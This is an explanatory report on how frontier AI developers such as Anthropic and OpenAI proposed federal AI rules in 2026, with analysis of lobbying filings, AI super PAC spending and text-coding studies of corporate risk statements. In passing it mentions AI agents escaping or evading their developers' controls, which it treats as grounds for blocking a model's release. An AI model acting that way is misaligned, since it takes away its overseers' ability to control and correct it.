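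Hashim also said the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. If so, the most likely reason is preemption. The draft would have given Washington a new power to intervene, but only when a catastrophe was imminent. If it also displaced a state law with a lower bar for intervention, there might be no authority left that could act earlier.

Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the draft contained "sensible policies" from the Advanced AI Framework, which the company had been promoting openly since June. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a longer answer from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government. Cimino said that policymakers had asked what the framework would look like as a bill. He said the draft did not include everything Anthropic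 wanted, partly because the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new for the company to have turned them into legal language. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, replied that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it is asking for. Anthropic then said it would revise the text.

In his December post, Amodei went further, accepting that the preemption clause was too broad and that the company should not have packaged the text like a complete bill. He said he had not read it himself because Anthropic was not seriously trying to pass it, whereas he had spent many hours a day for weeks on SB 1047.

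The defence is slightly embarrassing, since congressional staff had no way of knowing that the chief executive hadn't read what his lobbyists gave them. But the draft treated a model evading its developer's controls as one of three reasons to block a release, so it does not show that Anthropic was describing a smaller danger in private than in public. It does show a difference in remedies. Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down, while the federal bill his company had drafted would have let the government step in only at the last moment. Cimino's explanation for the difference is plausible, because five weeks is a short time to turn an essay into a statute, though it would have been long enough to withdraw the old draft.

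### Amodei's second essay

By the time the companies spoke again, Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the November elections and would take control in January. A spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said AI would be a top priority. Trump could still veto anything they passed, and Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, predicted that the Trump administration would do so (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

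In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for a federal law. Developers would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, and again before selling it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations they licensed, would test the models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. If a model posed an "unacceptable risk to the public", the government could block its training, internal use or release.

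The other three elements concerned access and speed. Every frontier developer would have to give evaluators employee-like access, as Anthropic had already done. A developer whose new model was much more capable than its predecessors would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. VandeHei and Allen put the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. Amodei also wanted legislation to moderate how fast capabilities advanced across the industry, though he still opposed a complete pause.

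All of these duties would apply to Anthropic, and some would be stricter than its own rules. The company had begun waiting 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on its successors, while the law Amodei proposed would require a wait of 60 or 90 days. Anthropic had also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said this was a precaution and that no incident had prompted it.

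The power to block would come with a "well-defined administrative process", which Amodei wanted as protection against arbitrary or secret decisions. In December he added that a body with unlimited discretion may approve models carelessly because it never has to justify itself, while one that must defend its decisions in court has to do the work properly. This argument has some merit, but in an emergency a developer's right to contest an order could keep a dangerous model running. The principle doesn't specify how long a temporary order could last, which would matter a great deal.

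Amodei abandoned the leaked draft's position on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wanted developers to remain liable for harm when they failed to take reasonable care, even if they had complied with the new law. This restores the element of liability that Anthropic called for in 2024 but did without in SB 53.

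Amodei called his proposals an early outline of possible legislation. The pending bills that Mowshowitz lists among Amodei's requests (the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills) concern China's access to American chips and would bind chip makers and exporters rather than Anthropic. A week later Amodei said Anthropic would support or try to amend state and federal safety bills depending on how well they fitted the five principles.

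### OpenAI's memo

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued in it for limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. They wrote that even if a company built a perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

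Under the proposal, developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds. Before crossing one, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards in place. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable themselves.

To measure capability they suggested perplexity, which Constantin reports they called their "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity scores how well a model predicts a text it has not seen:

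perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that appears in position i. (In practice models predict fragments of words.) A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 in 10 would have a perplexity of 10. If the probability were 1 in 5, the perplexity would be 5, so lower scores mean better prediction. A rule might, for instance, bar companies from going below 5 until they have shown that people can still monitor what their models do.

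An agreed number is harder to fudge than a phrase like "significant capability". But scores are comparable only if every company uses the same text and divides it up the same way. Later training can also make a model much better at hacking without improving its general prediction of text, so one model could be much more dangerous than another with the same score.

The memo didn't specify a first limit, who would check that companies kept to it, or a penalty for breaking it. In 2023 Altman had proposed licensing models above an unspecified threshold. Three and a half years later he had specified a unit for the threshold but still no figure. Without a figure, nobody can tell whether the limit would stop OpenAI from doing anything it plans to do. The memo was also aimed more at other developers than at Congress, and it proposed shared limits without addressing a pending bill. OpenAI's request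 in September for mandatory national rules with "evaluation gates" had been closer to a position on legislation. The memo is consistent with that request, since a threshold that a company may not cross without proof of safety is a kind of gate, but it doesn't specify whether an official could stop a company from crossing it.

The table sets the year's proposals side by side. A dash means that published accounts mention no position.

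| Proposal | Who tests or audits | Power to block a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Audits under federal standards | — | Preempts those on model development for three years |
| Senate talks, September | Still in dispute | Yes, with a challenge in federal court | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft, leaked in October | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Only for an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Preempts some |
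| Amodei's essay, November 30 | Government agencies or organisations they license | Yes, for an unacceptable risk, including during training and internal use | Leaves states free to go further in most areas |
| OpenAI's memo, November 30 | Developers show their safeguards; no checker named | — | — |

Executives at other companies made statements at about the same time. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Axios that there was "no path forward without regulation". Neither man specified a duty, so their statements are hard to compare with Amodei's. VandeHei and Allen's list for that week includes nothing from Meta or xAI.

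### The critics and the replies

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the bluntest response, calling the plan "regulatory capture". He wrote that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially labs with a single family of models, but that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses were adopting.

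Sacks is right about fixed costs, and his argument would be strong against a law that covered every model. But Amodei was writing about frontier models, and a revenue threshold like the one in the June draft would exempt most start-ups. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, since anyone can download and alter some of them. A law that addressed that worry would be more open to Sacks's objection than the one Amodei proposed. On December 6 Amodei said he had read economic theory on capture while working on SB 1047 and found that capture was real in some industries. He said critics' attempts to apply the theory to AI regulation made little sense, but he didn't explain why.

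Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised a different question of self-interest after the first essay. He agreed that competition for customers and investors was driving companies to take risks. But Anthropic was winning that competition, had recorded two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf thought readers should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power. A slower race could suit the leading developer, but a waiting period for much more capable models would affect that developer first and might give the others time to catch up.

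In his second essay, Amodei accepted part of Karpf's case. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one company that did not go along with the others could endanger everyone.

The AP report of September 27 suggested that the companies could gain influence before the midterm elections and a good price for their shares. It also quoted Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, who complained that talk of existential risk was again pushing aside dangers that already existed. She said of AI in military technology that "these systems are already used to kill people". She thought Silicon Valley was more comfortable discussing unproven threats than surveillance, warfare, the environmental harm from data centres or its own hacking incidents.

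Her complaint fits some of these subjects better than others. Amodei put a hacking incident at the centre of his September essay, so he did not avoid that subject. But the tests he proposed in November were for biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks, and would do little to stop a government from using a perfectly obedient model to watch its citizens or choose targets.

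An Anthropic spokesperson told the AP that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. It had, but what it asked for had changed. Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI pointed to the pause in training and said that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". Neither answered Shoker's point about present harms. The explanation based on share sales is hard to test, because a warning can attract investors who infer that the product is powerful and repel those who expect regulators to restrict it. Stopping work on the best models is less ambiguous, since it delays any income from those models.

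Mowshowitz made the opposite criticism, that Amodei's warnings were still too mild. He agreed with Amodei about state laws and liability, but objected that Amodei asserted without argument that careful companies could make the risks very small.

### Incidents or bills?

Companies kept warning about risk as legislators drafted stronger bills in 2026, so warnings do not always soften when regulation approaches. The narrower claim that they soften when a rule is about to become binding has hardly been tested in Congress. The June House bill was a discussion draft, the senators had not published a text, and the president opposed the whole idea. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there was still no new federal law. Companies risked less by supporting a strict rule in those conditions than they would have the day before a vote. In the EU, where enforcement was days away, OpenAI's public message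 left out the Hugging Face attack.

The dates help separate the effect of the bills from that of the summer's incidents. In June, Anthropic asked for a power to block releases. OpenAI didn't disclose the Hugging Face attack until July, so the attack can't explain Anthropic's request, but it could explain OpenAI's change in position. Altman opposed compulsory approvals in June, but by September OpenAI had paused training and was asking for mandatory rules.

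The kind of danger Amodei and Altman described is better evidence that they were responding to the incidents rather than to the Senate. Cruz was talking about biological and nuclear threats, and a company that wanted to echo the Senate would have warned about those too. Amodei and Altman talked about losing control of AI, which is what the incidents had involved. The warnings also accompanied changes inside the companies, such as OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's evaluators. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at both firms believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and a company that had invented a danger for politicians would not need to persuade its own engineers of it.

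An interview Altman gave to the podcaster David Senra on August 23, a month after the attack, doesn't fit this explanation well. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports his fear that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI. OpenAI's undated statement *built for broad benefit* has a similar emphasis: "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". OpenAI stressed the loss of human control much more after September, by which time another agent had escaped, Hawley had opened his investigation and Amodei had published his essay. An incident can change what a company believes about its models and also leave it needing to look responsible, and both probably happened at OpenAI.

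A new political audience does not explain the developers' warnings in September 2026. In 2025 they had borrowed the administration's language about American dominance. A year later, with the elections still two months away, they were contradicting a president who called such warnings a hoax.

It may explain more about November. Between the October leak and the second essay, Anthropic dropped broad preemption and changed the test for blocking a model from an imminent risk of disaster to an unacceptable one. Neither change followed from the July incidents. Safety advocates had demanded both, and a Democratic Congress would be more likely to welcome them. Amodei's explanation is that the draft had misstated the company's view of preemption and left out its newer ideas. In the December post, he said that he expected an intense few months for AI legislation and that it would soon be clear that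 Anthropic would support what it had promised to.

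## What lobbying and campaign spending records show

Lobbying disclosures are legally required filings on what a company spends on lobbying and which subjects it raises. They can show that Anthropic's lobbyists worked on a bill, but not whether they supported or opposed it, because the form has no space for a position. The filings therefore can't establish whether Anthropic supports the AI laws it has promised to support.

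### What companies have to report

US companies with their own lobbyists file a federal report every quarter. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists $890,000 in lobbying expenses for the last three months of 2025. It shows that OpenAI lobbied both houses of Congress, the White House and two federal departments. It describes the subjects in phrases like "Artificial intelligence, copyright" and names no bill. The form has no field for the company's position.

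The totals are approximate. ProPublica, a news organisation that publishes a database of these filings, notes that companies round to the nearest $10,000 and that some wrongly include other spending, such as state lobbying. Companies also choose among three accounting methods, two of them based on tax law, so two companies that did the same work could report different amounts.

In California, companies that employ lobbyists report their total payments and the bills they lobbied on, but not whether they supported or opposed those bills. Legislative committees list a bill's supporters and opponents in the analyses they publish before a vote. A company can stay off those lists by letting a trade group send the letter of support or opposition, as Google did when TechNet opposed SB 53.

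The EU Transparency Register covers organisations that try to influence EU institutions. Each one estimates its yearly spending and lists the laws it tracks, and senior Commission officials publish the dates and subjects of their meetings with lobbyists. The meeting records contain little about what anyone said. Perrigo had to make a freedom of information request to learn what OpenAI's employees told the Commission in June 2022.

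All three systems leave out a lot of influence. Trade groups file their own reports, which don't show what each member wanted. Public relations campaigns mostly fall outside the definition of lobbying. Under federal law, an employee generally counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for the company, so a chief executive can meet senators without registering. OpenAI's filing names four lobbyists, and neither Altman nor Lehane is among them.

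### One filing in detail

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026 is much more informative than OpenAI's. It lists twelve numbered bills, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the bills on China's access to chips that Amodei later asked Congress to pass. The entry for that bill reads "matters related to export controls and distillation". Distillation means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. The bill appears on the pages for computing, science and defence, and each page lists the same seven lobbyists and the same places they lobbied: the House, the Senate, the White House and the Commerce and Treasury departments.

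This entry shows that Anthropic lobbied on the bill that spring and which parts of it mattered to the company. It doesn't show which side Anthropic was on, since a chip maker trying to defeat the bill could have written the same line. We know Anthropic's position only because Amodei stated it elsewhere.

The filing also doesn't show how much Anthropic spent on the bill. Quartz (2026) reports a company total of $1.97 million for the quarter, which covers every subject from child safety to health care. The filing doesn't show whether the lobbyists discussed this bill with the Treasury either, because the form lists departments by page and each page covers many subjects.

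The filing does not name the Great American AI Act, which came out that June and had no number because it was a discussion draft. Anthropic's lobbyists may well have discussed it under the heading "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards". Someone searching the filings for the draft's name might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had ignored it.

### How much the companies spent

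Federal lobbying by AI companies has grown quickly. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reviewed new filings on October 21, 2026. According to its *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23 percent more than in the second quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. The three companies had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

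The table gives yearly figures for five companies where published counts allow. OpenAI's figures through 2025 are the sum of the quarterly filings listed by Ithildin, an unofficial online dossier, and the filing for late 2025. Anthropic's 2025 total comes from filings listed by Legilist, a lobbying database, and its 2023 figure comes from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The half-year figures for 2026 are from the Financial Times, as reported in Digi.no's Norwegian news item *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. A dash means these sources give no figure.

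| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.76 million | $2.99 million | $2.22 million by June |
| Anthropic | $210,000 | $250,000 in the last quarter | $3.13 million | $3.53 million by June |
| Google | — | — | $3.6 million in the third quarter | About $6.5 million by June |
| Meta | — | — | $5.8 million in the third quarter | $7.1 million in the first quarter, $5.9 million in the third |
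| Nvidia | — | — | — | Less than Anthropic in the second quarter |

Published lobbying totals often differ because some add outside lobbying firms' reported income to the company's own reported spending. The company's figure is supposed to include its payments to those firms, so adding the two can count the same money twice. For the first half of 2025, OpenAI's own filings total $1.18 million, but PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* cites a Financial Times figure of $1.8 million.

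POGO may have counted this way. Its percentages imply that Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. Anthropic reported $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, found that Nvidia spent less than Anthropic, so the total from the companies' own filings is less than $5.2 million. POGO's growth rates are still useful if it counted every quarter the same way, but its dollar totals aren't comparable with those from the filings.

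The large technology companies still spend much more on lobbying than the specialised AI developers, but Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) points out that the large companies also lobby on issues such as content moderation, trade, privacy and online safety. Meta's total is therefore a poor measure of its interest in AI rules.

### Does lobbying rise when a rule becomes more likely?

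Companies' quarterly lobbying spending doesn't closely track the progress of bills that would impose binding rules on frontier developers. If companies lobbied mainly to influence those rules, their spending should jump when a serious bill appears and level off when it fails.

Anthropic's spending rose 86 percent, from $840,000 in the last quarter of 2025 to $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026. Midway through that first quarter, the company wrote that there was "no federal framework on the horizon" (Anthropic, 2026). In the next quarter, when the House draft came out, its spending grew by only 26 percent. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) offers a better explanation for the earlier jump, which is that Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over which military uses of its models it would allow. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* for the first quarter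 lists the department's procurement and "Acceptable Use Policy" among its subjects.

OpenAI's spending rose from $620,000 to $920,000 in the third quarter of 2025, just after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. Meta spent almost the same amount in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, although senators were by then discussing a power to block models. Meta may have moved money from other subjects to AI, but its total would not show that.

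The 23 percent increase that POGO reported for the third quarter of 2026 fits the idea better, since it coincided with the Senate talks. But according to Quartz, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined spending also grew 23 percent in the previous quarter. Although the comparison is imperfect because POGO's figure includes Nvidia, there is no obvious surge in September.

Lobbying can also rise when companies see a chance to get rid of rules. Lobbying firms earned a record $37.2 million from AI work in the last quarter of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Trump issued his executive order against state AI laws that same quarter.

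Federal filings don't cover lobbying on state bills, which were the closest to becoming binding in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's federal lobbying spending fell from $480,000 to $430,000 in the third quarter of 2024, while it was opposing California's SB 1047.

Several other causes could produce the same upward trend:

- **Company growth.** A company that is expanding quickly hires more of most kinds of staff, including lobbyists. Experts cited by the Financial Times thought AI companies were building a more permanent presence in Washington.
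- **Government contracts.** The Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, many times what the company spent on lobbying that year.
- **Chip exports.** Nvidia sells chips abroad, and Anthropic wants tighter controls on such sales, so both have reason to lobby on the same bills.
- **Data centres.** Developers need electricity and building permits, and Anthropic's filings list energy infrastructure as a subject.

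Anthropic's filings allow a rough comparison of these causes. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, the company added nine numbered bills to the list in its filings. Judging by their titles and the company's descriptions, three concern military or intelligence work, two concern chips and two concern jobs. The others are a bill on threats to infrastructure and the GUARD Act, which Anthropic also filed under consumer safety. None is obviously about safety duties for frontier developers. Lobbyists may have spent many hours on such bills and reported the work under general headings, but the named bills suggest that much of the growth had other causes.

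### Campaign money on both sides

Campaign spending is easier to interpret because the groups say what policies they want. Most of the money goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest AI political network, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). By April 2026, the network said it had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

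Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stronger safeguards and has ties to three super PACs. It gave the second half in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that governments should be able to block dangerous models. It said neither donation could be used to influence an election. The donations could still help campaigns indirectly, because money for a group's policy work can free other donors' money for campaigns. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei also personally gave $1 million to the network.

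Meta set up its own committees. Issue One reported that Meta had pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to two of them, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project. The news aggregator Particle News puts Meta's funding at $45 million for the latter and $65 million for new partisan committees, but these sums may overlap. Meta's committees focus on state politics, where most of the binding rules have come from, so totals for spending on Congress largely exclude them.

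Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies, executives and investors. The group wants stricter campaign finance laws and treats the money as one industry's effort to buy influence. The total is misleading as a measure of opposition to regulation because it includes donations from both supporters and opponents of regulation. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was also wrong when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Public First Action, an AI safeguards group, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

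Brockman's donations are hard to reconcile with the November memo in which he and Altman asked for limits on AI's capabilities. The main target of Leading the Future, the network he funded, was a legislator who had written safety rules for frontier developers. Brockman could answer that the network also wants national rules, and that the memo came after the elections and the summer's incidents.

### The races and the advertisements

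That legislator was Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the combined total lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who also favoured regulation and had campaigned on AI safety.

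The table shows some of the races. The amounts for New York and South Carolina come from Stan, and the other figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, primary | $8.1 million against Bores, about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million from Leading the Future's network for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
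| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout in her primary, then $612,000 against her from a group favouring regulation | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th district | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

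White's count for South Carolina is lower, at nearly $4.1 million. Overall, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's tracker.

Win rates are a poor measure of what this money achieved. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White explains that super PACs can raise their success rate by giving small amounts to candidates who are almost certain to win. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC network that the AI groups copied, claimed to have backed winners in about 92 percent of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

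Voters were also responding to more than the candidates' views of AI risk. Democrats did well across the country, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) links some of their victories to anger over data centres. Graham's opponent in South Carolina called her "Data Center Darline".

Most of the advertisements avoided AI. Leading the Future attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In an ad described by CNN reporter Wright, the narrator said, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech." Bores said he had left Palantir because of that work. Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, had backed Leading the Future. Public First's affiliate replied with an ad, quoted by NBC News, about "right-wing billionaires" trying to buy the seat. In Texas, Leading the Future's network ran an ad promoting Chris Gober as a "Trump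 conservative". CNN found that the ad did not mention AI directly and referred only to "promoting American technology investment".

A few ads did discuss AI. In Kansas, a conservative group called Alliance for a Better Future paid for one that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit". But the ads mainly show what the networks thought would persuade voters, and so few discussed AI that they are almost useless as evidence of how the donors describe its dangers.

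The timing of the campaign money is better evidence of how companies respond to binding rules. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, a month after the Senate rejected the moratorium, when California's legislature was considering SB 53 and the RAISE Act was awaiting the governor's signature. It then spent more against one of RAISE's authors than in any other race in the table. This is the clearest link in these records between a particular rule and money spent against it.

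But the network did not spend more as federal rules became more likely. By October 26, 2026, with the Senate talks under way, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races and had $34 million left, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Sledge found that 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres. An endorsement from the AI industry had become a liability, which gave the network a reason to hold back regardless of how likely a federal law was.

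## What text studies can and cannot measure

Lobbying records show what companies spend, but very little about how dangerous they say AI is. Researchers try to measure that by coding documents, in which a person or a language model reads each text and records what it contains. No published study appears to compare frontier developers' statements before and after a bill advanced. The closest studies cover other companies or other kinds of statements, and one of them gives a good reason to be careful with coding as a method.

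### The same stakeholders in a survey and in writing

Between February 2020 and April 2021, the European Commission consulted the public on its plans for AI. Many stakeholders submitted a written text and also answered a survey, in which they rated their own concern about safety from 0 to 5. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) matched the texts to the survey answers for 348 of the 857 submissions, then had a language model score each text on the same scale.

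The model gave almost identical scores over five runs, with agreement above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the correlation between its safety scores and how worried the writers said they were about safety in the survey was 0.029, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The correlations for concern about rights and about explainability (whether people can understand an AI system's decisions) were 0.176 and 0.097.

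Much of the mismatch probably comes from how the questions were worded. The researchers asked the model whether a text talked about safety risks, while the survey asked stakeholders how concerned they were. Nearly everyone who mentions safety in a consultation expresses concern about it, so a trade association that rated its concern at 2 could get the same high text score as a charity that rated its own at 5.

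Batzdorfer and Santagiustina also combined the three topics, put both measures on a common scale and subtracted each stakeholder's survey score from its text score. This method makes the average gap zero. The 38 business associations had the largest positive gap, at 1.00, so their concern relative to other stakeholders was higher in their texts than in their survey answers. The 15 public authorities had a gap of −0.70.

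Batzdorfer and Santagiustina consider it plausible that the associations exaggerated their concern to look responsible, but say their data can't establish that motive. Associations may instead follow different conventions when they write to regulators, have more expertise to put into a long text, or interpret the survey questions differently. Part of the gap may also come from the measurement, since the text scores barely correlate with the survey answers. The survey answers went to the Commission too, so they may not reflect anyone's private beliefs.

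If the gap did reflect strategy, the strategy was to emphasize danger, because the associations sounded more worried in the texts they wrote to influence the law. But the consultation closed well before ChatGPT came out, and the study gives results by type of stakeholder, so it can't be used to compare frontier developers.

### What the larger studies count

US agencies ask for public comments when they are considering a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) counted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, governments, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Of businesses' citations to their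 own research, 64 percent were to preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed.

Tran and colleagues think this is hard to reconcile with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy. It also counts against the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information, at least through public comments. But the number of citations doesn't reliably show how much danger a company sees. A comment that denies any danger can have a hundred footnotes, and a developer might cite nothing when it describes its own unpublished test results, which regulators can't get elsewhere.

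*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) came closer to measuring positions. The researchers studied all 10,068 comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and used a language model to assign each substantive comment up to two of six "worldviews", such as accelerationist, safety advocate or national security hawk. They also read 45 submissions closely, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They classed OpenAI and Meta as accelerationists. Anthropic was their main example of a safety advocate, but they also counted it among the national security hawks.

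The model's instructions were to classify a comment as hawkish if it emphasised American leadership in international competition. Even if such a comment discussed risk governance, it could count as "responsible AI" only if it clearly focused on fairness or ethics. A company could therefore have changed category by adopting the administration's vocabulary, without changing its view of the danger. In a trial, two language models agreed on about 85 percent of the worldview labels, but both could have made the same mistakes. The comments also can't show whether any company had changed, because everyone was answering the same request at the same time.

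Annual reports do allow a comparison over time. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* covers more than 30,000 of them, for the years 2020 to 2024. Besides counting keywords, two researchers read 444 sentences about AI risk from 50 companies and sorted them by hand. They reported how often they agreed, and also Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of sentences on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. For competitive risks, they agreed on 82 percent of the sentences, but kappa was only 0.60, which implies that they would have agreed on about 55 percent by chance. Kappa was higher for risks to society, at 0.82.

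In those 50 companies' reports, the researchers found no mention of dangerous AI capabilities or of AI displacing workers. The largest technology companies tended to attribute harm to other people's misuse of AI rather than to their own systems. The paper also notes that companies often under-reported climate and cybersecurity risks until regulators required more. OpenAI's compliance document under the EU's Code also suggests that binding rules can lead a company to say more about danger.

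In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked beyond annual reports, searching the websites of 200 of the world's largest listed companies and coding 539 documents against a list of 24 AI risks. From this they estimated that 62 percent of the 1,000 largest companies publicly acknowledged none of the risks. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

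The figure for misalignment excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers that discuss the subject most, because they were not listed on a stock exchange. The coding also recorded only whether a company acknowledged a risk, so one clause on biological weapons would get the same code as a whole chapter.

### Interviews and a word count

Documents leave out most of what happens in private, so some researchers have asked people who see it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, including academics, think tank staff and people who had worked in Congress. In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a way companies influence policy. Examples included telling lawmakers that regulation would mean losing an arms race with China, and drawing attention to some uses of AI and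 away from others.

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the fear behind many accusations of regulatory capture. Most thought that US policy on general-purpose AI had not yet been captured. But Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models, so the interviews describe the companies from outside.

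The paper also says that many companies that support regulation in public are "often much less supportive in private". It attributes this claim to two press reports, though the claim would be important evidence if it came from the interviews. One of the reports is by Perrigo, whose 2023 article revealed OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels, so anyone who cites both Perrigo and Wei for the claim is partly counting the same evidence twice.

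*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, looked for methods of influence in news coverage of large AI events. It identified 27 patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles can show that a method exists, but how often they mention it depends partly on what journalists find newsworthy.

A Financial Times word count is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison of frontier developers. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that about 5 in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. Anthropic's rate had roughly halved since the same period in 2023, when binding rules for frontier developers were much further off.

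That fall could mean that a company softened its language as regulation approached, but it could also happen at a company that was warning more often. Suppose Anthropic published 50,000 words in the first half of 2023, with 10 risk words per 1,000, and 200,000 words in the first half of 2026, with 5 per 1,000. Its rate would have halved while its number of risk words doubled from 500 to 1,000. A company with more products publishes more product announcements, which lower the rate even if it issues as many warnings as before.

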